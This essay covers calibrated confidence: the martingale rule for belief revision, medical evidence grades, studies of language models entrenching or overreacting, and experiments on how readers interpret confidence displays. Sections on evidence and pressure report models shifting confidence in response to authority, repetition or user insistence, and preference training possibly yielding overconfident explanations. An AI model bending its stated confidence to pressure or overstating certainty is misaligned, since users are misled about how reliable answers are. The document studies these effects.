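Add this up over every step from a starting confidence p until the answer is known. Each squared confidence in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. The last confidence is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its square averages p. The expected total is:

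p − p² = p(1 − p)

If a claim has probability p and the forecaster is calibrated, the squared changes in that probability should add up to p(1 − p), on average, by the time the claim is settled. This is also the Brier score that an honest forecaster should expect. At 0.8 the total is 0.16. A large semaglutide trial with a 2/3 chance of raising the probability to 0.95 and a 1/3 chance of lowering it to 0.5 would contribute (2/3 × 0.15²) + (1/3 × 0.3²) = 0.045, a little over a quarter of that total.

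Both coins start at 0.5, so both have the same expected total movement of 0.25, although the estimate for the tested coin is far more resilient. The coins differ in when the movement happens. Suppose people could toss each coin as often as they liked before the toss they care about. Those practice tosses would account for a third of the expected movement for the unknown coin but only about half a percent for the tested coin, where nearly all the movement would come with the toss itself. A statement of resilience therefore needs a horizon, such as "after the next large trial" or "within two years".

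A second result limits how often a high confidence can collapse. Let x be the chance that a confidence starting at p ever falls to q or below. Whenever that happens, the claim has at that moment a chance of at least 1 − q of being false. These cases alone contribute at least x(1 − q) to the overall chance that the claim is false, which is 1 − p. So:

x ≤ (1 − p)/(1 − q)

A sound 90% can fall to 50% at most 0.1/0.5, or one time in five, however long people wait and however often they check.

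| Confidence now | Expected squared movement until the answer is known | Chance of ever falling to 50% or below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | at most 2% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | at most 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | at most 20% |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | at most 40% |

The limit gives an early warning, because checking it doesn't require knowing which claims are true. If a model gave 90% confidence to each of 100 claims on unrelated subjects, and new evidence has since lowered its confidence in 35 of them to 50% or below, then almost certainly either the original confidence was too high or the model overreacted to the evidence. Passing the check doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, because a model that ignores all new evidence also passes, since its confidence never changes.

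The limit still allows small falls to happen often. A confidence of 0.95 can drop to 0.9 up to half the time, so the "established" label needs a separate judgement of how well a claim would survive a damaging study.

### Medicine's attempt to grade stability

Medical reviewers have long tried to tell readers how firm their conclusions are. Many use GRADE, which rates the evidence for a treatment effect as high, moderate, low or very low. To choose a rating, they consider the risk of bias in the studies, how precise and consistent the results are, how directly the results bear on the question, and whether unfavourable results may have gone unpublished.

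The meaning of the grades has changed. Under the older wording, "high" meant that more research was "very unlikely to change our confidence in the estimate of effect", and "low" meant that more research was likely to change the estimate. The newer wording describes how close the estimate probably is to the true effect. Both wordings are still in use. Kitaw, Abate and colleagues (2024) print the older definitions in a table in *Virological outcomes of third-line antiretroviral therapy in a global context*, but explain their own "low" rating in the newer terms.

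There are good reasons to prefer the newer wording. If a disease is so rare that nobody will run another trial, a poor estimate may stand for decades, which makes the likelihood of change a poor guide to accuracy. An estimate can also remain unchanged because every later study repeats the same flaw, so stability is good evidence of truth only when the new studies could have exposed a mistake.

An American version of GRADE combines the two ideas, defining strength of evidence as how close findings are to the true effect and how likely they are to remain stable. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) tested whether this version's grades predict stability. They took 50 sets of randomized trials graded "high" in Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical research. They cut each set off at earlier points, for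 example after its first four trials, which produced 160 partial sets.

Professional reviewers graded the partial sets without seeing the final result. Gartlehner and colleagues counted an early estimate as stable if the full set of trials gave an effect of similar size and didn't change its statistical significance. They tried three definitions of "similar" and compared the results with what 208 producers and users of reviews had said they expected:

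| Grade | Partial sets | Expected to stay stable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | at least 86% | 71–76% |
| Insufficient (very low) | 24 | at most 33% | 54% on the strictest definition |

Estimates graded "moderate" were about as stable as expected. Overall, though, the grades hardly separated estimates that lasted from those that didn't, with a C index (equivalent to AUROC) between 0.56 and 0.58.

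The result for "high" is uncertain because it rests on only 17 estimates, of which 13 (76%) remained stable. If the true rate were 86%, 13 or fewer would remain stable by chance about one time in five.

The design probably also made low-grade evidence look more stable than it is. Every set of trials in the study eventually earned a "high" grade, so early findings that later research left unresolved were excluded. The early trials also counted toward the final estimate, which made the early and final estimates more alike. Gartlehner and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a grade predicts whether a particular estimate will last, but the 54% shouldn't be read as the share of weak medical evidence that holds up in general.

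Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion, stated in their title, *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence*. They also found no systematic difference in the size of treatment effects between the two kinds of evidence. A low grade is therefore a reason to expect revision but does not indicate its direction, as the martingale property requires.

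An estimate can change without overturning a claim. If new trials halve the estimated benefit of a drug, the claim "the drug reduces heavy drinking" is still true. Someone who uses a medical evidence grade to judge how well a claim will hold up should check how far the estimate would have to move before the claim became false.

### When a scientific field changes its mind

Support for a claim can also shift across a whole field over decades. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, used a language model to trace such a shift in research on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Physicists explain that in classic superconductors, vibrations in the material bind electrons into pairs, but they still disagree about why some materials superconduct at unusually high temperatures.

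The model scored about 18,000 highly cited papers from 1950 to 2025 on how strongly each supported nine possible mechanisms of superconductivity, using a scale from 0 to 5. Vibrations had the most support in the early papers. Their share fell as support for rival explanations grew, especially after the discovery of a new family of superconductors in the late 1980s. The discovery in the early 2000s that magnesium diboride is a superconductor strengthened the case for vibrations again.

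Part of this shift reflects a change in which materials are being discussed. A mechanism that explains superconductivity in one family of materials may not explain it in another, so evidence about a new family needn't overturn what physicists believed about the old one. The claims "vibrations cause superconductivity" and "GLP-1 drugs reduce heavy drinking" both need a fixed scope.

The share of papers supporting a mechanism isn't the probability that it is correct, and Cheng and colleagues warn against treating a small share as a refutation. They also chose papers by their long-run citations, which favours work that later scientists found useful. Their record of what the field believed in 1970 therefore includes some hindsight.

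Careers, funding and textbooks can make a consensus slow to respond to new evidence, so it doesn't have to follow the martingale rule, but a reader's own confidence should. If expert support for a view has risen every year and a reader expects the evidence to keep pointing the same way, the reader should already be more confident in it than today's experts are on average.

### Do models drift towards what they already think?

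Researchers can use the martingale property to test how models revise their confidence, without needing an answer key. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's view changes as it reasons. They used forecasting questions, opinions posted on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the text favoured a given answer at each stage.

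The score is the slope of a line fitted to many questions:

change in confidence = slope × starting confidence + constant

If a model updates properly, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high confidences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, with three instructions on each of the three kinds of question. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations when the model reasoned by itself. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on the Reddit opinions. With a slope of 0.103, the gap between a view that starts at 0.9 and one that starts at 0.1 widens by about 8 percentage points in each step of reasoning.

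Telling the models to think critically hardly helped, with an average slope of 0.072 compared with 0.075 with no instruction. Having two copies of a model debate each other worked better on forecasting questions, where none of the 18 slopes was statistically significant.

A positive slope doesn't always mean stubbornness. Suppose a model starts at 0.7 on questions where the answer is yes 90% of the time, and at 0.3 on questions where it is yes 10% of the time. If its reasoning then finds the right answer every time, its average confidences move to 0.9 and 0.1 and the slope is 1, far above anything in the study, because the starting confidences were too close to 0.5. But a model that added ten percentage points to every confidence would get a slope of zero, even though its drift is perfectly predictable.

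All three negative slopes came from paper reviews in which the model was instructed to stick to its first impression. This is also odd, because entrenchment should have been strongest in those reviews.

On forecasting questions, setups whose slopes were further from zero also had worse Brier scores, so the drift there was probably harmful. But because the setups used different models and prompts, the comparison can't show that the drift caused the errors. On paper reviews, He and colleagues found no such correlation.

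#### The opposite result with new data

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found no entrenchment in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to find the best candidate in a large set, such as the combination of ingredients that made a chemical reaction work best. In each of ten rounds, they chose a batch of experiments and saw the results. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to be in the best combination.

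Akke and colleagues used the slope and a second measure, from the economists Augenblick and Rabin, that uses the same algebra as the p(1 − p) result. On average, the sum of an honest confidence's squared changes should equal the fall in uncertainty. If a confidence goes from 0.8 to 0.5 and back to 0.8, it has moved a lot with no overall fall in uncertainty. That can happen to one claim by chance, but it shouldn't be typical.

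On both measures, the models' confidence moved more than the results justified, and it moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. The pattern persisted when Akke and colleagues replaced chemical names with generic labels and when they disguised the whole task.

They also found a flaw in the original Martingale Score. Suppose the model that reads the reasoning rates a confidence as 0.7 when it is really 0.6. The next rating will probably be closer to 0.6, so the confidence will appear to fall. Similarly, a rating that is too low tends to be followed by an apparent rise. These errors make the slope negative even for a model that updates perfectly. In a simulation of such a model, the slope was −0.035 before correction and 0.002 after, which is close enough to zero to be due to chance.

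The overreaction in the chemistry experiments remained after this correction. Because the error lowers slopes, it can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and it may have made the entrenchment look smaller than it was.

The two studies are compatible. The models studied by He and colleagues reasoned without receiving new facts, while those in the chemistry study received new data every round. Models may become more confident in a view as they reason without new evidence, then give too much weight to the next result they receive. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies used different models and tasks. Someone updating the semaglutide claim could give the model the full list of trials in a new session, instead of adding the latest trial to an old conversation and asking what has changed.

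### Evidence and pressure

A model's confidence should move when it reads something that is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. The size of the step follows from Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the message if the claim is true / chance of the message if it is false)

A confidence of 0.8 in the semaglutide claim means odds of 4 to 1. A trial result that is three times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't raises the odds to 12 to 1, or a confidence of about 0.92. A user is often just as likely to write "Are you sure? I really doubt it" whether or not the drug works. In that case the message isn't evidence about the claim, and the model's confidence should stay at 0.8, since any change would be a response to pressure.

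Repeated reports with a common origin can raise a model's confidence without adding much evidence. If three websites report the same trial, the second and third reports add almost nothing. A model that counted each report as a new trial would reach odds of 108 to 1, or a probability of 0.99.

Authority is harder to classify, because a health agency's statement can be good evidence when the agency has checked the research. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied authority and evidence separately. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Grok-3, to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then presented a counter-claim. They attributed it to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and described its evidence as anything from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial.

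When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source by itself produced larger shifts. The models shifted more readily on exaggerated claims than on clearly false ones, which is reasonable because an exaggerated claim leaves room for a more moderate view.

Qi and Lerman describe the response to false claims as near zero in every model, but Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.264 on their scale for these claims, higher than GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B averaged on either of the other kinds of claim. The scale is also hard to interpret because it divides each shift by the strength of the source and the evidence. A one-point shift in response to a Reddit user with a pilot study counts 16 times as much as the same shift in response to the World Health Organization with a large trial. Each model also wrote its own counter-claims, so some may have faced better arguments than others.

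Small changes in wording also matter. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models everyday situations and asked how likely a conclusion was before and after adding a sentence that began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion.

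Across 15 setups, with models including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average movement was 16 to 29 points in the right direction. In 13 of the setups, the hearsay wording reduced it by 2 to 9 points. Trusting hearsay less is sensible, but it wouldn't explain why the hearsay wording also made models more likely to move the wrong way in several setups. Jhang makes no claim about whether the movements were the right size, because the situations have a correct direction but no correct probability.

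The experiment also showed that movement in confidence is harder to measure when models are asked for a single number, because they often answered at the very end of the scale. A confidence of 100% cannot rise, and under the martingale rule it should never fall. Asking for five weighted estimates made these extreme answers less common in all 15 setups.

Jhang describes a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues in which models had to choose between conflicting documents. The models preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but the preference reversed when a claim from the less credible source appeared several times. The study measured which document a model favoured, so it doesn't show how much repetition would change a model's stated confidence.

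### Testing a model's forecast of its own revisions

He and colleagues and Akke and colleagues measured how confidence moved after the fact. Neither team asked a model to say beforehand how far it expected to move, which is what a reader needs from a statement of resilience. A test of such forecasts could work like this:

1. Collect several hundred claims for which new evidence is due, each with a fixed scope. Updated medical reviews are a good source. French, McDonald and colleagues (2005), in *Investing in updating*, followed 362 Cochrane reviews from 1998 to 2002 to see whether their conclusions changed. For a language model, the updates must come out after its training data ends.
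2. Give the model the existing evidence and ask for its confidence. Ask also for the chance that the next update will bring this confidence to 0.5 or below, and for the squared movement it expects.
3. When the update appears, give the model the old and new evidence in a new session and ask for its confidence again.
4. Compare the forecasts with what happened, using the Brier score for the chance of a fall and the squared error for the expected movement.

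The forecasts should beat two simple alternatives. One predicts the same movement for every claim, and the other predicts a fixed share of p(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence in the claim. If the model can't beat the second, its statements about resilience give no information beyond its confidence.

Suppose the model assigns the semaglutide claim a probability of 0.8 and forecasts a two in three chance that the trial will raise it to 0.95 and a one in three chance that it will lower it to 0.5. The trial results are disappointing, and the probability falls to 0.45. The forecast of a fall gets a Brier score of (1/3 − 1)², or 0.44, and the squared change in probability is 0.1225, compared with the forecast value of 0.045. A single surprise like this doesn't show that the forecast was bad.

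The test needs two control sessions for each claim. In the first, the model gets an unrelated text of the same length as the new evidence, which shows how much its confidence varies at random. If each reading has a random error of about 5 points, the squared difference between two readings will average 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, even when nothing has changed. This amount should be subtracted from the measured movement. In the second, the model gets a message that insists the claim is wrong without giving a reason. Any movement beyond that seen in the first control measures the effect of pressure.

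A model could still get a perfect score by predicting that its confidence won't change and then not changing it. To prevent this, the test should also score the second confidence against the truth or, where the truth isn't known, against the judgement of experts who have read the same evidence. Alternatively, the model could forecast how much a separate panel's confidence will change, since it can't make that forecast come true by keeping its own confidence fixed.

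## Showing confidence to readers

A calibrated 80% is of little use to a reader who doesn't notice it, or who thinks it means the model has already checked the answer. Researchers have tested how people respond to a model's wording, confidence ratings and sources, but they have often measured only trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. A good display should make people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, so a rise in average trust isn't necessarily an improvement.

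### What people think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested 301 people in the United States. In the first experiment, participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They couldn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The AUROC figures show how well each separated right answers from wrong ones:

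| Model | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (mini version) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, and on multiple-choice questions they were overconfident in the models. Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%, probably less than people expect of a chatbot. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' own confidence was a much better guide on the same questions.

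A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began "I am not sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence closely matched these phrases. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at spotting wrong answers. Readers of long explanations had an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for readers who saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

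Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit of honest wording by keeping only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination improved. However, no reader in the study used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence, so the study doesn't show how readers would adapt to one.

Participants' own answers didn't become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Readers could sometimes recognise a doubtful answer but didn't have a better one. A warning is therefore most useful when people can look the answer up or ask somebody who knows.

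### Ratings on a single screenshot

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied confidence ratings and sources in three ways. Several of them did the work at Meta, which makes a chatbot.

In initial interviews with eight AI users aged 16 to 29, some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings mid-interview. Eight interviews can't show how common each reading is, but they are a good reason to explain next to the percentage what it means.

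In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, most thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health (79%), legal matters (77%) or finances (72%). But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

Finally, 5,151 American AI users each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with one of six displays:

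- no indicator
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with wording that expressed high or low confidence

Readers rated answers shown with high confidence 3.77 on a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, and those shown with low confidence 3.62. The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is small for a change in confidence from 30% to 85%. Initial trust was slightly higher with labels than with percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations.

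Participants then learned whether the answer was right. After that, they trusted right answers 1.9 standard deviations more than wrong ones, and the type of display no longer had a significant effect on trust. This is unsurprising, because a confidence rating gives no further information about a particular answer once the reader knows whether it is right.

The experiment also couldn't show whether accurate ratings help people, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. It shows that a rating on one static screenshot barely changes people's impressions, but someone who uses a chatbot every day might learn which ratings to rely on.

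Even an accurate warning can do harm. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers. Suppose highlighting leads readers to reject 6 more wrong answers and 10 more right ones. They are worse off if both mistakes are equally bad, but better off if accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad as rejecting a right one.

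### How a chatbot's answer replaces "I don't know"

People may become less willing to admit ignorance when a chatbot offers them an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and chose questions that the study's AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first four experiments, they could choose whether to see the AI's answer, and in the last it appeared automatically.

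The table gives the share of "I don't know" responses, including blanks. In the conditions with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing.

| Study | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

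The widely quoted fall from 44% to 3% is the largest of the five, but the others are also large. In Study 2, without money at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it. Across the conditions without money in Studies 2 to 4, people answered 9.2% of questions correctly with AI and 27.5% without it. Money made people seek the AI's advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still did badly. In Study 3, people with AI would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents.

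Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots usually right can reasonably treat a chatbot's answer as evidence and become more confident after reading it. The drop in right answers is more worrying, because it means some people got questions wrong that they would have got right by themselves.

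The experiments don't show how people respond when AI advice is usually right, and they didn't test whether adding a confidence rating to the advice would bring back some of the "I don't know" responses.

### What "very likely" means to a reader

Official definitions of probability words do little to make people interpret those words in the same way. David Budescu and colleagues tested this with the IPCC's likelihood scale, a table that defines such words. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, they found that people's interpretations often differed from the table's definitions, and that showing people the table reduced the differences only slightly.

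People tended to read the words as probabilities closer to 50% than intended. A reader might therefore take "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, to mean 75%. Interpretations also varied so much that the ranges for different words overlapped, and people sometimes put the words in the wrong order.

The official ranges don't perfectly match ordinary usage either. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people usually take "likely" to mean about 70%, but the IPCC's range for it runs from 66% to 100%. A writer who is 95% sure can write "likely" under the IPCC's rules and leave readers much less confident than the evidence supports.

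Putting the number next to the word saves readers from looking it up. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note that people often ignore guidelines supplied alongside a text. Their experiment with 924 people included words paired with numbers, such as "very unlikely (05–20%)".

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists and officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read short texts about statistics such as unemployment or migration. Some texts gave only the figure, some added a numerical range, and others added a sentence saying the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

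These are the combined effects of adding uncertainty, in standard deviations:

| | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range lowered trust much less than the sentence did, and its effect on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from zero. The range also showed readers how large the uncertainty was, so this isn't purely a comparison of numbers with words. But readers made little use of the size. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, readers didn't find the figure significantly more or less uncertain.

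Writing "an estimated 116,000" instead of "116,000" didn't reduce trust, but it didn't make the figure seem more uncertain either, so readers probably learn nothing from a hedge this weak.

The results were similar outside the laboratory. Readers of a live BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% alone, with "an estimated" before it, or with both "an estimated" and a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, the range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from an experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people, in which a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but didn't affect trust in the source.

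Average reactions can hide differences between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

Readers can reasonably trust an uncertain figure slightly less than a precise one. It is less clear how far these results apply to chatbots. A range around an unemployment rate is different from an 80% chance that a claim is true, and people may judge a statistics office differently from a language model.

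### Would users leave a model that hedges?

The commercial objection is that people prefer confident answers and will switch to a chatbot that gives them. An article in ScienceAlert argues that confidence thresholds like those proposed by Kalai and colleagues would reduce hallucinations but harm the user experience. Its hypothetical example is ChatGPT saying "I don't know" to 30% of queries.

Some evidence supports the objection. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a model's answers and less willing to act on them. Steyvers and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer longer, more detailed explanations, and suggest that training on these preferences may produce explanations that are too convincing. A company that optimises for immediate approval could therefore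 unintentionally produce an overconfident model.

But a model can express doubt without refusing to answer. "Probably exenatide, about 60%" still gives the reader an answer, so the 30% scenario is a stronger argument against frequent refusals than against showing confidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the hedges also made people's own answers more accurate, which should matter to customers whose mistakes have consequences.

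Confident errors can drive users away too. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said that after such an error "I would probably not use AI again". In their experiment, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points on a five-point scale after a high-confidence answer and 0.41 after a low-confidence one, counting right and wrong answers together. They conclude that people judge confident errors more harshly. Part of the difference may be because high confidence raised trust at the start, so it had further to fall.

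None of these studies followed users long enough to see whether they left. People may say they want to know when a chatbot's answer is uncertain and still choose a chatbot that never indicates it. A company could test this by showing calibrated confidence to a random half of its users for several months, then comparing how many users in each half stay and how often they act on wrong answers. Until somebody publishes such a test, the objection seems strong against frequent refusals but weak against marking the few doubtful claims.

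### Numbers, words, labels or sources

| Format | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Readers can apply their own cut-off | People disagree about what it measures |
| Word | It fits naturally into a sentence | People attach very different probabilities to it |
| Evidence label | It can cover how firm the evidence is | It needs a definition, and none of these experiments tested it |
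| Source | Readers can check the claim | Many won't open it |

Sources are the only format that lets readers check a claim themselves, but they can also create false confidence. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their answers. People who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on the model, though some overreliance remained. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* adds that citations can raise trust even when they support a claim only weakly. Showing the relevant excerpt next to the claim should help, and Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred this because it made checking easier.

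More detailed confidence ratings aren't necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ratings for single tokens, for relations stated in an answer and for the whole answer. Token ratings made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them detect errors. With ratings for relations, people opened fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because they relied on the ratings instead of checking. Rating the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, which is useful only if they had been too confident.

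For lay readers, the evidence favours expressing confidence as a word with a number beside it, along with an explanation of the number and an excerpt from a source. The explanation should be short, because extra length raises readers' confidence without helping them spot errors.

There is much less evidence on experts. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic weren't significantly better at judging the model's answers, but they were members of the public, not specialists. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, more educated women were more accepting of a confidence interval, while less educated women found it confusing and trusted the information less. Experts probably benefit most from seeing the probability together with the evidence behind it, because they can judge the trials themselves and choose their own cut-offs.

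The semaglutide claim could then appear in two versions:

A general reader could be told, "Semaglutide probably reduces heavy drinking in adults with alcohol use disorder (about an 80% chance). About 8 in 10 claims with this rating turn out to be true. A large new trial could change the rating." For the same claim, a doctor could be told, "The probability is 0.80, with medium evidence and medium agreement. The next large trial could raise it to 0.95 or lower it to 0.50."

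An excerpt from a review would follow the first version, and a list of the trials and their results would follow the second. The "8 in 10" sentence is misleading unless somebody has checked the ratings on similar claims. A developer should also test both versions with their intended readers, using some right answers and some wrong ones, and count how often readers rely on the right answers and reject the wrong ones.
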